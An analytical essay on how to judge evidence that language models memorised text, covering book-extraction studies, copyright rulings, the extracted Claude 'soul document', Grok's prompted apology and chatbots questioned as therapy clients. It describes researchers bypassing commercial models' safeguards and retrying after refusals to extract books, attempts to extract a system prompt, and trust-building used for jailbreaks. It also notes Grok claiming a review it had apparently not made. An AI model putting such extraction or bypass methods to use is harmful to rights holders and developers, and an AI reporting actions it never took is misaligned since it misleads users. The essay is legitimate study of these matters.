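Ten tokens is seven or eight words. A study without controls would have reported that the model had memorised 7.54% of the passages, although the same procedure flags text outside the model's training data about a quarter as often. For 50 tokens, the floor of 0.04% comes from a single control that the model continued correctly, and that control turned out to be contaminated, so the true ratio is probably higher than 18.

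Cooper and colleagues estimate how much the model has memorised by subtracting the floor from the rate for training passages. This leaves out passages that the model has memorised but could also have guessed, so the estimate is a minimum. The same difficulty arose with BERT's facts.

The 10-token figure is still larger after the subtraction, but the two columns have very different false-positive rates, so Cooper and colleagues used generation probabilities to set both rates to about 0.1%. A 10-token continuation needed a probability above 95% to count as memorised, because so many of the 10-token controls were easy to guess. For 50 tokens, the threshold was about 9 in a million. At these thresholds, the model had memorised at least 2.64% of the passages when judged on 50 tokens, but only 1.06% when judged on 10.

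Longer matches are therefore rarer but reveal more. The usual minimum is fifty tokens, but some researchers set it much lower. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which Cooper and colleagues criticise, counts every matching run of five or more words as recovered text.

### Text that models complete without training on it

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found that models could complete some passages word for word even though those passages weren't in the training data. Completing a passage therefore seems to be unreliable evidence that the model memorised it.

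Cooper and colleagues reply that the training data may have contained the passages in a slightly different form. Liu and colleagues did not remove near-duplicates, such as copies with different punctuation or one changed word. A model that trained on such a copy and then completes the passage has memorised it in any useful sense. Cooper and colleagues therefore count a passage as part of the training data if the data contains anything sufficiently close to it.

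This is partly a disagreement about definitions. If "trained on" means that the exact string was in the data, Liu and colleagues are right that a completion doesn't establish it. A completion also can't show which copy of a text a company used, since a famous paragraph from a novel might have come from a pirated book or from a review that quoted it. Cooper and colleagues point out only that near-duplicates could be present, without showing that they explain every completion.

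Their second reply, which doesn't depend on near-duplicates, is that the controls measure how often models complete text they never saw. OLMo's false-positive floor was 1.84% for 10 tokens and at most 0.04% for 50, so 10-token matches are weak evidence and 50-token matches are much stronger. We can infer little from a false positive under one procedure about a different procedure with its own controls.

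By the same reasoning, the strength of the evidence depends on how many attempts a passage takes compared with similar passages the model hasn't seen. The comparison is needed because a language model could produce almost any text given enough attempts, just as a monkey at a typewriter would eventually produce Shakespeare.

### Whole books

The conformal test suits random samples from a large collection. For a single book, Cooper and colleagues measured every passage instead. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from its training data and compared each book with one that the same author published after the training data ended in December 2023. In two of the pairs, by Dan Brown and Suzanne Collins, both books belong to the same series.

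The researchers moved a window along each book, using 50 tokens as the prompt and calculating the probability of the next 50. They then removed text that the newer book had borrowed. Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen. They took the highest probability among the newer book's remaining passages, rounded it up to the next power of ten, and used it as the threshold for the older book. Finally, they calculated how much of the older book the passages above that threshold covered.

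| Book in the training data | Newer book by the same author | Threshold | Share above threshold | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10<sup>−21</sup> | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10<sup>−27</sup> | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10<sup>−24</sup> | 31.3% | 28.4% |
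| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10<sup>−24</sup> | almost none | |

A probability as small as 10<sup>−21</sup> can still count as evidence, because it is the product of 50 probabilities and works out at about 38% per token. Maintaining that average over 50 tokens is hard with unfamiliar prose, and the model didn't do it anywhere in *The Secret of Secrets* once the borrowed text was removed.

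Training on a book does not always lead a model to memorise it. Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct* was in the training data like the other books, yet only one of its passages scored above the threshold. The test would therefore not have shown whether Llama trained on the novel.

These percentages come without a false-positive rate. Neighbouring windows share most of their text, so a book's passages aren't independent samples, and each threshold depends on one passage in one control book. Two books by the same author also aren't necessarily equally predictable. Llama's training data probably included reviews and summaries of *The Da Vinci Code* (2003) but none of a novel from 2025. Those descriptions of the plot and characters could make the older book easier to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on the book itself. Using the best score from an entire book as the threshold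 gives some protection against this, and the last column gives more.

### Memorised but out of reach

A passage with a probability of 10<sup>−21</sup> will never turn up in practice. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which reaches 95% after about 3/p attempts. For this passage that is 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> attempts, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

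Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractably memorised only if it scores above the threshold set by the controls and the model is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts. They chose a 95% chance of success within 100,000 attempts, which requires a probability of about 3 in 100,000 per attempt, or 81% per token. By this standard, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, while 68.5% counts as memorised. Allowing up to five tokens of difference per passage raises the extractable share to 18.7%.

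Which number matters depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether users could obtain pages of the novel should look at the 12.3%, and someone asking what the weights contain should look at the 68.5%. (Courts have had to consider both questions.)

The extractable share also depends on how the text is generated. Beam search, which follows many possible continuations and keeps the most promising, recovered 10.4% of the novel word for word, using about as much computation as 20 ordinary attempts per passage. That included 1.8% of the book that 100,000 random attempts would probably have missed. Beam search requires control over how the model chooses its tokens, which people have with a downloaded model but generally not with a commercial one.

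### Books from commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial systems between mid-August and mid-September 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They chose thirteen books, mostly because earlier work had found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily. Eleven were under copyright in the United States. They gave each model the first few words of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply came close enough to the real text, they kept asking for more, sometimes hundreds of times, without supplying any more of the book. They also bypassed some of the systems' safeguards.

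These companies don't publish their training data or give access to the probabilities needed for the conformal test. Ahmed and colleagues instead measured how much of each book appeared in the output, using a procedure designed to ignore coincidences. A program finds runs of words that the book and the output share in the same order. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins runs separated by up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. The score, called near-verbatim recall, is the number of matching words left divided by the length of the book. It doesn't count words in the gaps or text the model produced out of order.

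For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the score was 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Even a low score can represent a lot of text, such as the roughly 3,200 words in GPT-4.1's 4.0%.

The study had one negative control, *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. None of the models continued its opening correctly, so the researchers did not attempt the long continuation. The control therefore doesn't show how often a model would produce 100 matching words of an unfamiliar book if someone kept asking. Failure at the first step doesn't reliably separate old books from new ones either, because all four models also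 failed to continue the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that circulates in widely used training collections.

That control matters little for the main results because the matches are so long. Gemini's longest near-verbatim passage from *Harry Potter* was 9,070 words, and the only text the researchers had supplied was from the book's opening. A prompt that short can't specify thousands of words, and nobody could guess them. The case is still strong for matches of a few hundred words, but it depends on general experience with long matches rather than on a false-positive rate measured for these systems.

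Ahmed and colleagues chose different settings for each of the four models to get as much text as possible, and mostly report the best single run, so the scores aren't a ranking of the models. Cost limited the number of books. The *Harry Potter* run cost about $120 with Claude and $2.44 with Gemini. They describe their results as a loose lower bound on what the models had memorised. GPT-4.1, for example, usually refused to continue after the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more text when they restarted at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals.

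GPT-4.1 scored zero for overlap with *A Game of Thrones*, although it wrote a scene with the same characters facing the same enemies in the same snowy forest, in different words. The overlap measure rightly excludes such similarities, since a model could have learned the plot from summaries. But copyright can cover more than near-verbatim copying, so a score of zero doesn't rule out infringement.

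## Song lyrics, books and news articles in court

A copyright judge usually has to decide whether a text is in the model's weights, whether ordinary users would ever obtain it, and who is responsible when the model produces it. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others, but lawyers on both sides tend to offer evidence as if it did. In a 2025 ruling from Munich, the judges relied on the simplicity of the prompts in answering all three.

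### Nine songs and a plain question

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I, case 42 O 14139/24) mostly found for GEMA on 11 November 2025. Its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), describes the prompts in detail.

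GEMA's lawyers gave ChatGPT a song's title and asked for the lyrics or the chorus, and then for the first and second verses. Some chats used GPT-4. Others used GPT-4o through custom agents, which are versions of ChatGPT that a subscriber sets up with standing instructions. The lawyers instructed these agents to act as lyrics experts who knew every song and could reproduce it correctly and in full. They also switched off web search, so the agents couldn't look the songs up.

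OpenAI replied that the lawyers had provoked the outputs by testing prompts repeatedly and by giving the agents the role of an expert. It said its models store no training data, only patterns learned from the data as a whole. It also argued that the user alone makes any copy that appears in a chat, because the user's prompt determines what the model writes.

The court reasoned that the models must contain the lyrics. Neither side disputed that OpenAI had trained on them. The prompts were very simple, the outputs recognisably matched the songs, and the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The judges cited Cooper and Grimmelmann on this last point.

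This argument relies on the likelihood ratio but has no control. The expert role doesn't weaken it much, because telling a model that it knows every song makes it more likely to produce something that looks like lyrics but doesn't help it find the right words. Still, the lawyers could easily have run a control by asking the same agents for the lyrics of songs released after the models' training ended and counting how many lines they got right.

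The missing control hardly matters for a long verse, but it matters more for "Männer", where the court identified a word-for-word match of only four lines, or 15 words. Each line begins with "Männer" ("men"), which the lawyers had supplied in the title, so the model had to produce the other eleven words. It still seems very unlikely that it produced all eleven in the right order by chance, but a match of that length is much weaker evidence than a whole song.

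Meese's English summary of the judgment, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025), describes comparing lyrics with outputs as sufficient even when the training data is unknown. This goes further than the judgment, which approved the method for cases where the training data is known and mentioned measures of the model's certainty for cases where it isn't. When a company denies having trained on a text, the output must also serve as evidence that it did.

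### A riddle in reply

OpenAI gave the court its own prompt to show that a user can provoke an output. The prompt contained thirteen small tasks, each with a one-word answer, and an instruction to join the answers into a sentence. The tasks included finding another word for "without breath", multiplying six by six, and giving the surname of the goalkeeper Manuel who won the 2014 World Cup with Germany (Neuer, which also means "new"). The result combined lines from the choruses of "Atemlos" and "36 Grad", another of the nine songs.

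The court agreed that users can provoke outputs but thought this example helped GEMA, because the lawyers' prompts were nothing like it. The comparison does favour GEMA. The riddle's clues determine every word and its position, so a model that had never seen either song could solve it. The output is about equally likely whether or not the lyrics are in the weights, so it is no evidence of what the weights contain. A song's title doesn't determine its lyrics in this way.

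### Lyrics that were partly invented

OpenAI also pointed out that almost none of the outputs were word-for-word copies. It said they were hallucinations and therefore not reproductions of training text. GEMA answered that the models had stored the complete lyrics and that randomness in choosing tokens had introduced the errors.

The court asked whether an original part of each song was still recognisable in the output. It had no doubt about five songs, and for the other four it identified the part that matched. ChatGPT gave the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" exactly and then invented a first verse. It gave the four lines of "Männer", the first verse and chorus of "Über den Wolken", and the chorus of "Es schneit" with different punctuation. The court held that copyright protected each of these parts on its own and that the invented text around them didn't make them unrecognisable. OpenAI wanted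 the judges to assess each reply separately, but for "36 Grad" they treated the chorus and the invented verse as one output.

That approach can decide whether an output infringes copyright, but it is less useful for determining what the weights contain. The exact chorus of "36 Grad" is good evidence that the model had stored the chorus, but the invented verse is no evidence that it had stored the real one. Yet when the court rejected OpenAI's defence under the text and data mining exception, which allows copying for automated analysis, it said that the models had absorbed the lyrics completely. The outputs it quoted for "36 Grad" and "Männer" don't establish this.

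GEMA's explanation could still be right, since a model may have memorised a verse and yet produce something else. OpenAI could have tested this by comparing the probability its models gave the real verse with the probabilities they gave verses they had never seen. The invented verse does suggest that a model under pressure to recite a song will make up what it can't recall, which makes the exact chorus harder to dismiss as a product of the pressure.

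How closely an output must match a text to infringe its copyright also depends on the kind of text. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, explain that American law gives "thin" protection to news articles that mainly convey facts, so only near-identical copying infringes. Novels with well-developed characters get "thick" protection, which can cover a retelling in different words.

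### The appeal, and a second case about music

The Munich case still had no final decision on 31 July 2026, according to a news agency report in Rhein-Zeitung, *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno*. In April 2026, Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* reported that OpenAI was appealing the judgment, which the company said misunderstood how its models work. Hogan Lovells' case tracker, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

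On that day the same chamber ruled largely for GEMA in a case against Suno, a company whose model generates songs. GEMA's prompts were much fuller this time. According to DATEV's *Urteil-GEMA-gegen-SUNO*, each contained the song's title, the desired style and the complete original lyrics. Suno argued that any similarities arose partly because such prompts narrow the range of possible songs. It also argued that the user was responsible because GEMA had repeatedly refined the prompts.

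But GEMA was suing over the music, not the lyrics, and its prompts specified no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. A long prompt can therefore reveal as little about the disputed content as a short one. Suno's point about narrowing has some merit, since lyrics constrain the rhythm of a tune and can suggest its phrasing. Prompting the model with the lyrics and style of songs released after its training would show how much of a melody the lyrics and style reveal. This ruling isn't final either.

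### Many attempts at a news article

OpenAI had made a similar argument in New York, where The New York Times sued it in December 2023. In a court filing two months later, the company said the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts to get its articles out of the models. It added that the newspaper had fed the models parts of the articles it wanted them to reproduce.

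Only the last of these complaints is directly about whether the text is in the weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann's reply to Cowen answers it, because the models continued with text that wasn't in the prompt.

Tens of thousands of attempts could produce short matches by chance, but not long ones. In the comparison of Dan Brown's novels, no passage of the unfamiliar book had a probability above 10<sup>−21</sup> once the borrowed text was removed. At that probability, 100,000 attempts would have about a 1 in 10<sup>16</sup> chance of producing the passage even once. News prose is probably more predictable than a thriller, so the exact figure doesn't apply to it, but the chance could be many times higher and still be tiny.

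The number of attempts matters much more when the question is what ordinary users would obtain. If a request succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, somebody who tries it once will almost certainly fail, which supports OpenAI's claim that normal use doesn't produce such text. But if users make ten million such requests, the model will produce about 1,000 copies. To estimate the harm, a court needs both the success rate and the number of people making that kind of request.

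In spring 2025 a federal judge allowed the newspaper's main copyright claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling didn't settle how the newspaper had obtained the text or what the text showed about the models.

### Fifty words from a book

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over the use of their books to train Meta's Llama models. The federal court in San Francisco ruled for Meta on 25 June 2025, finding that the training was fair use, an American exception that allows some copying without permission. A separate claim, that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them, remained open.

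The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) quotes the court's findings about what Llama could reproduce. An expert had used adversarial prompts, which are designed to make a model repeat its training text. No model produced more than fifty words and punctuation marks from the authors' books. The judge concluded that people could not use Llama to read the books or gain any other meaningful access to them.

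The judge needed this finding to assess whether Llama harmed the market for the books, and a fifty-word excerpt will not replace a novel. But fifty words and punctuation marks is roughly the length researchers usually require before they call a passage memorised. If the expert's prompts didn't supply the words, an exact match of that length would suggest that the model's weights stored some of the text.

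One of the plaintiffs was Ta-Nehisi Coates. His *We Were Eight Years in Power* was among the books that Cooper and colleagues later tested, and by their measure Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly a third of it. This doesn't contradict the court, since memorised text can be impractical to extract. The court also mentioned that Meta had trained its finished models not to "memorize" and output certain text. Such training can make a model less likely to output a passage, but that doesn't show that the passage has been removed from the weights.

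"Meaningful access" also depends on who is trying to extract the text. Meta publishes Llama's weights, so a finding about prompts, even adversarial ones, doesn't cover everything a determined person could recover from a downloaded copy with methods such as beam search.

### An expert who used a language model as a judge

Prompting experiments reach American courts through expert witnesses, so the parties also argue about whether a judge should admit an expert's method. The legal news service Mealey's reported one such dispute on 18 August 2026 (*Authors*, 2026). A proposed class of authors had asked a federal judge in California to admit an expert's opinion that an AI model memorises authors' styles and works, which the other side wanted excluded. The dispute was partly about the expert's reliance on a language model for his testing, a method known as "LLM-as-judge", in which one model assesses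 another's texts. The authors replied that this was no reason to exclude him and that his opinion easily cleared the low bar for admissibility.

Federal judges decide such disputes under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires an expert's opinion to be the product of reliable methods. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision in 1993, judges have been able to consider a method's known or potential error rate. For a language model used as a judge, that would include how often it reports memorisation where there is none. An expert could measure this by mixing the outputs with comparable text from a model that never trained on the authors' books, without telling the judging model which is which. If the judging model flags both about equally often, its verdicts are little evidence of memorisation, even if its explanations sound sensible.

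"Styles and works" combines two different claims, which may be a worse problem with such an opinion than its use of a language model. A model could learn to imitate an author from other books, reviews or parodies without storing a page of the author's work. A judging model may be well suited to recognising a style, but for word-for-word copying, a program that compares the texts is simpler and much easier to check.

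### What the simplicity of a prompt can show

The Munich court used "simple" to describe prompts that were short, ordinary and free of lyrics. These properties often occur together, but a prompt can have one without the others.

| Prompt | Simple? | Text supplied by the prompt | Would a long match suggest that the text is in the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Repeat this verse", followed by the verse | Yes | All of it | No |
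| "What are the lyrics of [title]?" | Yes | The title | Yes |
| OpenAI's riddle of thirteen tasks | No | All of it, as clues | No |
| Hundreds of requests to continue a novel, after bypassing safeguards | No | The opening words | Yes |

The answer in the last column follows the third column, not the second. So a court that wants to know what is in the weights should ask how much of the disputed text the prompt supplied, and how well the same kind of prompt works on text the model has never seen. The simplicity of a prompt is a useful shortcut because a short question can't contain much of a song. LG München I came closer to this test in its discussion of responsibility, when it noted that GEMA's prompts were open and didn't dictate any content.

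Even a good test of the weights doesn't settle whether a model is legally a copy. Haviv and colleagues argue that successfully extracting a book doesn't establish that the model is a copy, because the person doing it brings prior knowledge, such as passages from the book. They compare the model to an encrypted PDF that nobody has the key to. The file contains as much information as the readable version, but arguably isn't a copy. Matched controls can deal with the problem of prior knowledge, but they can't show how accessible a text must be to count legally as a copy.

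The Munich court took nearly the opposite view on that issue, holding that a model can contain a copy even if retrieving it is difficult or requires full access to the weights. By this reasoning, GEMA could have won its claim about the model itself without using simple prompts to extract the lyrics, if it had other proof that the model contained them.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy. As Taylor Wessing notes, the judge accepted that such models can memorise images but had no evidence that this one had memorised any of Getty's copyrighted works. The two rulings therefore differ less on the technology than their results suggest.

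The simplicity of a prompt is much more relevant to whether ordinary users would obtain a text, since people do ask chatbots for song lyrics by title. But it isn't enough, because a simple question may rarely work. GEMA submitted further outputs for all nine songs, some of them in reply to requests for guitar chords. These make a fluke less plausible, but the success rate can't be calculated without a count of the failures. GEMA had also switched off web search for its agents, which was necessary to test the weights. A user with search switched on might get the lyrics from a website instead, and the chat would then not be evidence of whether the model had memorised them.

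The Munich court held OpenAI liable because it controlled the copying. OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and designed their architecture, while the users had contributed only a short question. The judges accepted that control could pass to a user who provokes an output. The riddle is an easy example, since its author effectively wrote the sentence. Responsibility is harder to assign when someone bypasses a model's safeguards and has it recite a novel that it memorised in training. The text comes from the company's model, but the user has deliberately overcome the measures meant to prevent that output.

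A court could reasonably hold either or both of them responsible, and the prompt is only part of the evidence. The Munich judges also considered what OpenAI knew. They found the company at least negligent because a 2021 paper, co-written by an OpenAI employee, had shown that training text could be extracted from GPT-2, and OpenAI had helped confirm the matches.

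## What chatbots say about themselves: a recovered training document and prompted confessions

The courts could compare a chatbot's output with a published song or book, but outsiders usually have no original to check when a chatbot describes its own instructions, history or feelings. They can only look at how someone obtained the description and ask what else could have produced it.

### A document called "soul overview"

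Most companies start each conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions to the model that the user doesn't normally see. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Richard Weiss tried to get the model to reveal its system prompt. The software developer Simon Willison quotes his account in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (2025). Claude models since Claude 4 had invented sections at the start of their system prompts, and Weiss was used to this. But Opus 4.5 several times included a section named "soul_overview", which struck him as a rather specific name. He regenerated one of the replies ten times, and the only difference was a missing remark in brackets.

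Weiss went on to recover about 14,000 tokens (roughly 10,000 words) of a document on the character and values that Anthropic wanted Claude to have. He concluded that the document wasn't part of the system prompt and that Anthropic had used it in training. Willison saw Weiss's post but didn't write about it at first, because nobody had confirmed it. This was reasonable, since each piece of evidence had a weakness.

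### What ten matching replies show

Repetition looks like strong evidence because a person who makes up a long story rarely tells it the same way twice. With a language model, the variation comes mainly from sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. If the model gives token i a probability p<sub>i</sub>, then at temperature T the program picks that token with probability

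p<sub>i</sub><sup>1/T</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub><sup>1/T</sup>

Lowering the temperature makes the program more likely to pick the most probable token, and at a temperature of 0 it always does. If a model is making something up and has two possible next tokens, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the program will pick the 60% token every time at that setting.

| Temperature | Chance of picking the likelier token | Chance that ten replies all pick it |
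|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 84% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

A model that invents a capital for Norlandia at temperature 0 will therefore invent the same one every time, and the same goes for an invented section of a system prompt, however long. Ten matching replies are then about as likely if the document is invented as if it is real, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. We can't tell from the one missing remark how random Weiss's replies were, because commercial systems can vary slightly even at temperature 0.

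At temperature 1, ten matching replies would be much stronger evidence of memorisation. For a 1,000-token reply to have a 90% chance of being repeated exactly, the model has to give each token a probability of about 99.99% on average. Models rarely assign probabilities that high when composing new prose, but they can when reproducing memorised text.

Even then, the repetition would only show that something had fixed the wording. It could be a training document, as Weiss thought, but it could also be a hidden prompt, or a stock passage that the model had learned to produce during training without ever having seen it written down. (The prompt that made BERT answer "bishop" for every subject also produced consistent answers.) All ten regenerations followed the same conversation, so if anything in it had suggested the text, it would have done so ten times. The section's appearance in other cases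 was better evidence that the conversation hadn't suggested it.

### Detail, other people and earlier models

The name "soul_overview" is some evidence that Claude was recalling a real document, because a model that was improvising would more probably have chosen a dull name like "safety_guidelines". But one odd name is easy to invent, and the text was less distinctive. Its opening paragraph describes Anthropic as a company that thinks AI may be extremely dangerous but builds it anyway, betting that it is better to have safety-focused developers at the forefront. Anthropic had said this publicly for years, so Claude could have written the paragraph from what it had learned about the company elsewhere. A detail is strong evidence if the model was unlikely to guess it and somebody can check it, but nobody outside Anthropic could check the name.

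Other people who obtained the same text could show that Weiss hadn't made it up and that it didn't come from something specific to his conversations. They couldn't rule out that the model had made it up and repeated it consistently, because they would be prompting a model with the same weights. Once Weiss had published the text, they would also have to keep all of it out of their prompts.

Earlier models often invented sections, which lowers the starting odds that this one is real. If one in 20 of the unfamiliar sections that Claude models produce were real, the other evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 19 to bring this one to even odds.

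Someone could also have used those inventions as a control, by regenerating an invented section from an earlier Claude model ten times at the same temperature. If it came out as consistently as the soul document, the soul document's consistency would mean little. Another control would be to ask Opus 4.5 for a section with a made-up name, such as "heart_overview", and see whether it also produced ten matching copies. The calibrated tests that researchers use for memorised books would be better, but outsiders can't run them on Claude.

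On balance, the evidence favoured a real document, mainly because the text was so long and the section kept appearing. The strength of that evidence depends on the sampling temperature.

### Confirmation, and a longer published version

The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character* reports that Amanda Askell, an ethicist at Anthropic, confirmed on X on 1 December 2025 that the document was real. In her post, which Willison quotes, she wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude on the document, including in supervised learning, where a model learns to imitate example texts. She said that people at Anthropic called it the "soul doc" and that Claude had clearly picked up the name. She added that the extractions weren't always completely accurate but that most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document".

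Her confirmation is stronger evidence than any number of regenerations because she had been working on the original. It establishes that the document existed and that Anthropic trained on it, but not that every sentence in Weiss's copy matches the original.

Anthropic published the full document, now called a constitution, on 21 January 2026. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that it is over 35,000 tokens long, more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for Opus 4.5. That prompt is therefore far too short to have contained Weiss's text, which supports his view that the text came from training.

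The constitution can confirm parts of the extracted text but can't show that other parts are wrong. Askell said in December that she was still revising the document, and the published version is about two and a half times as long as Weiss's. If a long passage appears in both, it was almost certainly in the version Anthropic used for training, because Weiss posted his text weeks before the constitution came out. If a passage appears only in Weiss's text, Claude may have made it up or Anthropic may have cut it. If it's only in the constitution, Anthropic may have added it later or Claude may have left it out. To measure how accurate the extraction was, someone would have to compare it with the version Anthropic used for Opus 4.5.

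Publication also makes the experiment hard to repeat on newer models. Anthropic released the constitution under a licence that lets anyone copy it, so a later model, including another company's, could have learned it from the web.

### Training on a text and believing it

The confirmation shows that Anthropic trained Claude on a description of good values, not that Claude holds them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reproduce nearly all of *1984*, but that isn't evidence that it supports the Party. The soul document is a more interesting case because Anthropic used it to shape the model's behaviour. Still, the words are Anthropic's, and they describe what "we" want Claude to be like. Claude's ability to recite them gives us no reason to think it agrees with them.

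The model's behaviour is more informative. The document includes a request that Claude watch for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. Willison suggests that this could help explain why Opus resists such attacks better than other models, though it remains vulnerable. Anthropic may well have trained this resistance in other ways too, so testing his suggestion would require two models that differ only in whether they were trained on the document. A difference in their resistance would show that the document changed Claude's behaviour, but not that Claude believes the document.

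### An apology on request

A month later, many news organisations were less cautious than Willison. Users of X had been using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. Grok's account then posted a message expressing deep regret for generating an image of two young girls on 28 December 2025. The message called this a failure in safeguards and added that "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues".

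Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) quotes the user's prompt, which asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Most outlets covering the story left this out. Newsweek wrote in its headline that Grok "Apologizes". IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* called the message a formal apology and dated it 28 December, although the post it reproduced is dated 1 January 2026. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* mentioned that a user had demanded a "sincere apology" but attributed the admission to X itself. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) reported that a user had requested the apology and that xAI had said nothing for days, but still wrote that Grok had "admitted" generating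 the images.

Another reply came from a less leading prompt. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, an article on the press coverage, quotes a headline that Reuters later changed, "Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing' on X". The words about minimal clothing also appear in a Grok reply that The Daily Beast quotes. A user had asked whether Grok had generated such pictures, which at least left room for a "no", and Grok replied that it had reviewed recent interactions and that there were isolated cases. But a chatbot can write that it has reviewed something without having done so, and the reply is evidence of a review only if the software had given the model records to look at.

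Other users asked for the opposite. According to Techdirt, a request for "a defiant non-apology" produced a message that dismissed the image as just pixels and suggested that anyone who couldn't handle innovation should log off. Another version gave the apology in the voice of the *Star Wars* character Jar Jar Binks.

These replies show that Grok's tone came from the prompt, so the apology is not evidence of regret. They don't show that its factual claims were false. Both the apology and the defiant reply included the claim that Grok had generated the image, but the people who requested them had already accepted this, and the image itself was better evidence. There was no similar evidence for the claim that xAI was reviewing the matter. Almost any corporate apology contains a line like that, so Grok would probably have written it whether or not xAI was reviewing anything. Techdirt saw no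 evidence that the company thought anything had gone wrong. It cites Wired, which several days later counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress that Grok had published in under five minutes.

SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reports that X Corp announced on 15 January that Grok would no longer generate images of real people in a state of undress where this is illegal. California was already investigating the images. A company's statement can be insincere too, but the people who make it know what the company is doing, and others can hold them to it. The announcement doesn't make Grok's statement about a review evidence, because a company facing so much criticism was likely to review something anyway.

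Claude's soul document was generated text, and most of it seems to have been accurate. Techdirt's conclusion that a language model cannot confess and only produces plausible-sounding responses is therefore too sweeping as a rule about evidence, though it is good advice about apologies. A request for an apology, made underneath the offending image, supplies nearly everything a short apology needs, while a request for a system prompt contains almost nothing of a 10,000-word document about Claude's character.

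### Chatbots as therapy clients

Prompts can also suggest an answer without asking for it. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy patients for up to four weeks. They told each model that it was the client and they were the therapist, and asked it questions from a list written for human clients. They repeatedly reassured the models with lines like "You can fully trust me as your therapist", partly to build trust that they could later use for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. They then gave the models, still in the client role, about twenty psychological questionnaires on topics including anxiety, depression, shame and personality.

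Gemini's answers compared its early training to waking up in a room with a billion televisions on. They called the people whose feedback had shaped it "Strict Parents" and described safety testing as gaslighting. Grok's answers described frustration at "hitting those invisible walls". ChatGPT's were more guarded, and Claude refused to play the client. Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT all reached the thresholds for several disorders when scored like human patients, and Gemini's results were the most severe.

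Khadangi and colleagues argue that the answers "go beyond role-play" and that the models have internalised a description of themselves as distressed, though they don't claim that the models suffer. Their reasons are that the stories stayed coherent over dozens of questions, matched the questionnaire results, differed between models, and persisted when the mode and format changed.

Role-play would explain all of this about as well. A competent actor stays in character for a whole evening and would fill in a questionnaire as the character would, and two actors given the same part would develop it differently. The scores also often changed with the format of the test. ChatGPT in its standard mode scored 47 out of 80 for worry when given one question at a time, and 16, the lowest possible score, when given the whole questionnaire at once.

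The researchers say they never told a model that it was traumatised or described its training as abuse. But a therapist who asks a client about early years, fears and self-criticism implies that the client is a person with a past and some troubles. The researchers acknowledge that the models' training data includes many therapy blogs and trauma memoirs. Gemini described a "specific memory" of a 100-billion-dollar error about the James Webb telescope. Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, made this error in 2023, and newspapers covered it widely. The Gemini 3 models in the study could have learned about it from the coverage but couldn't remember making it.

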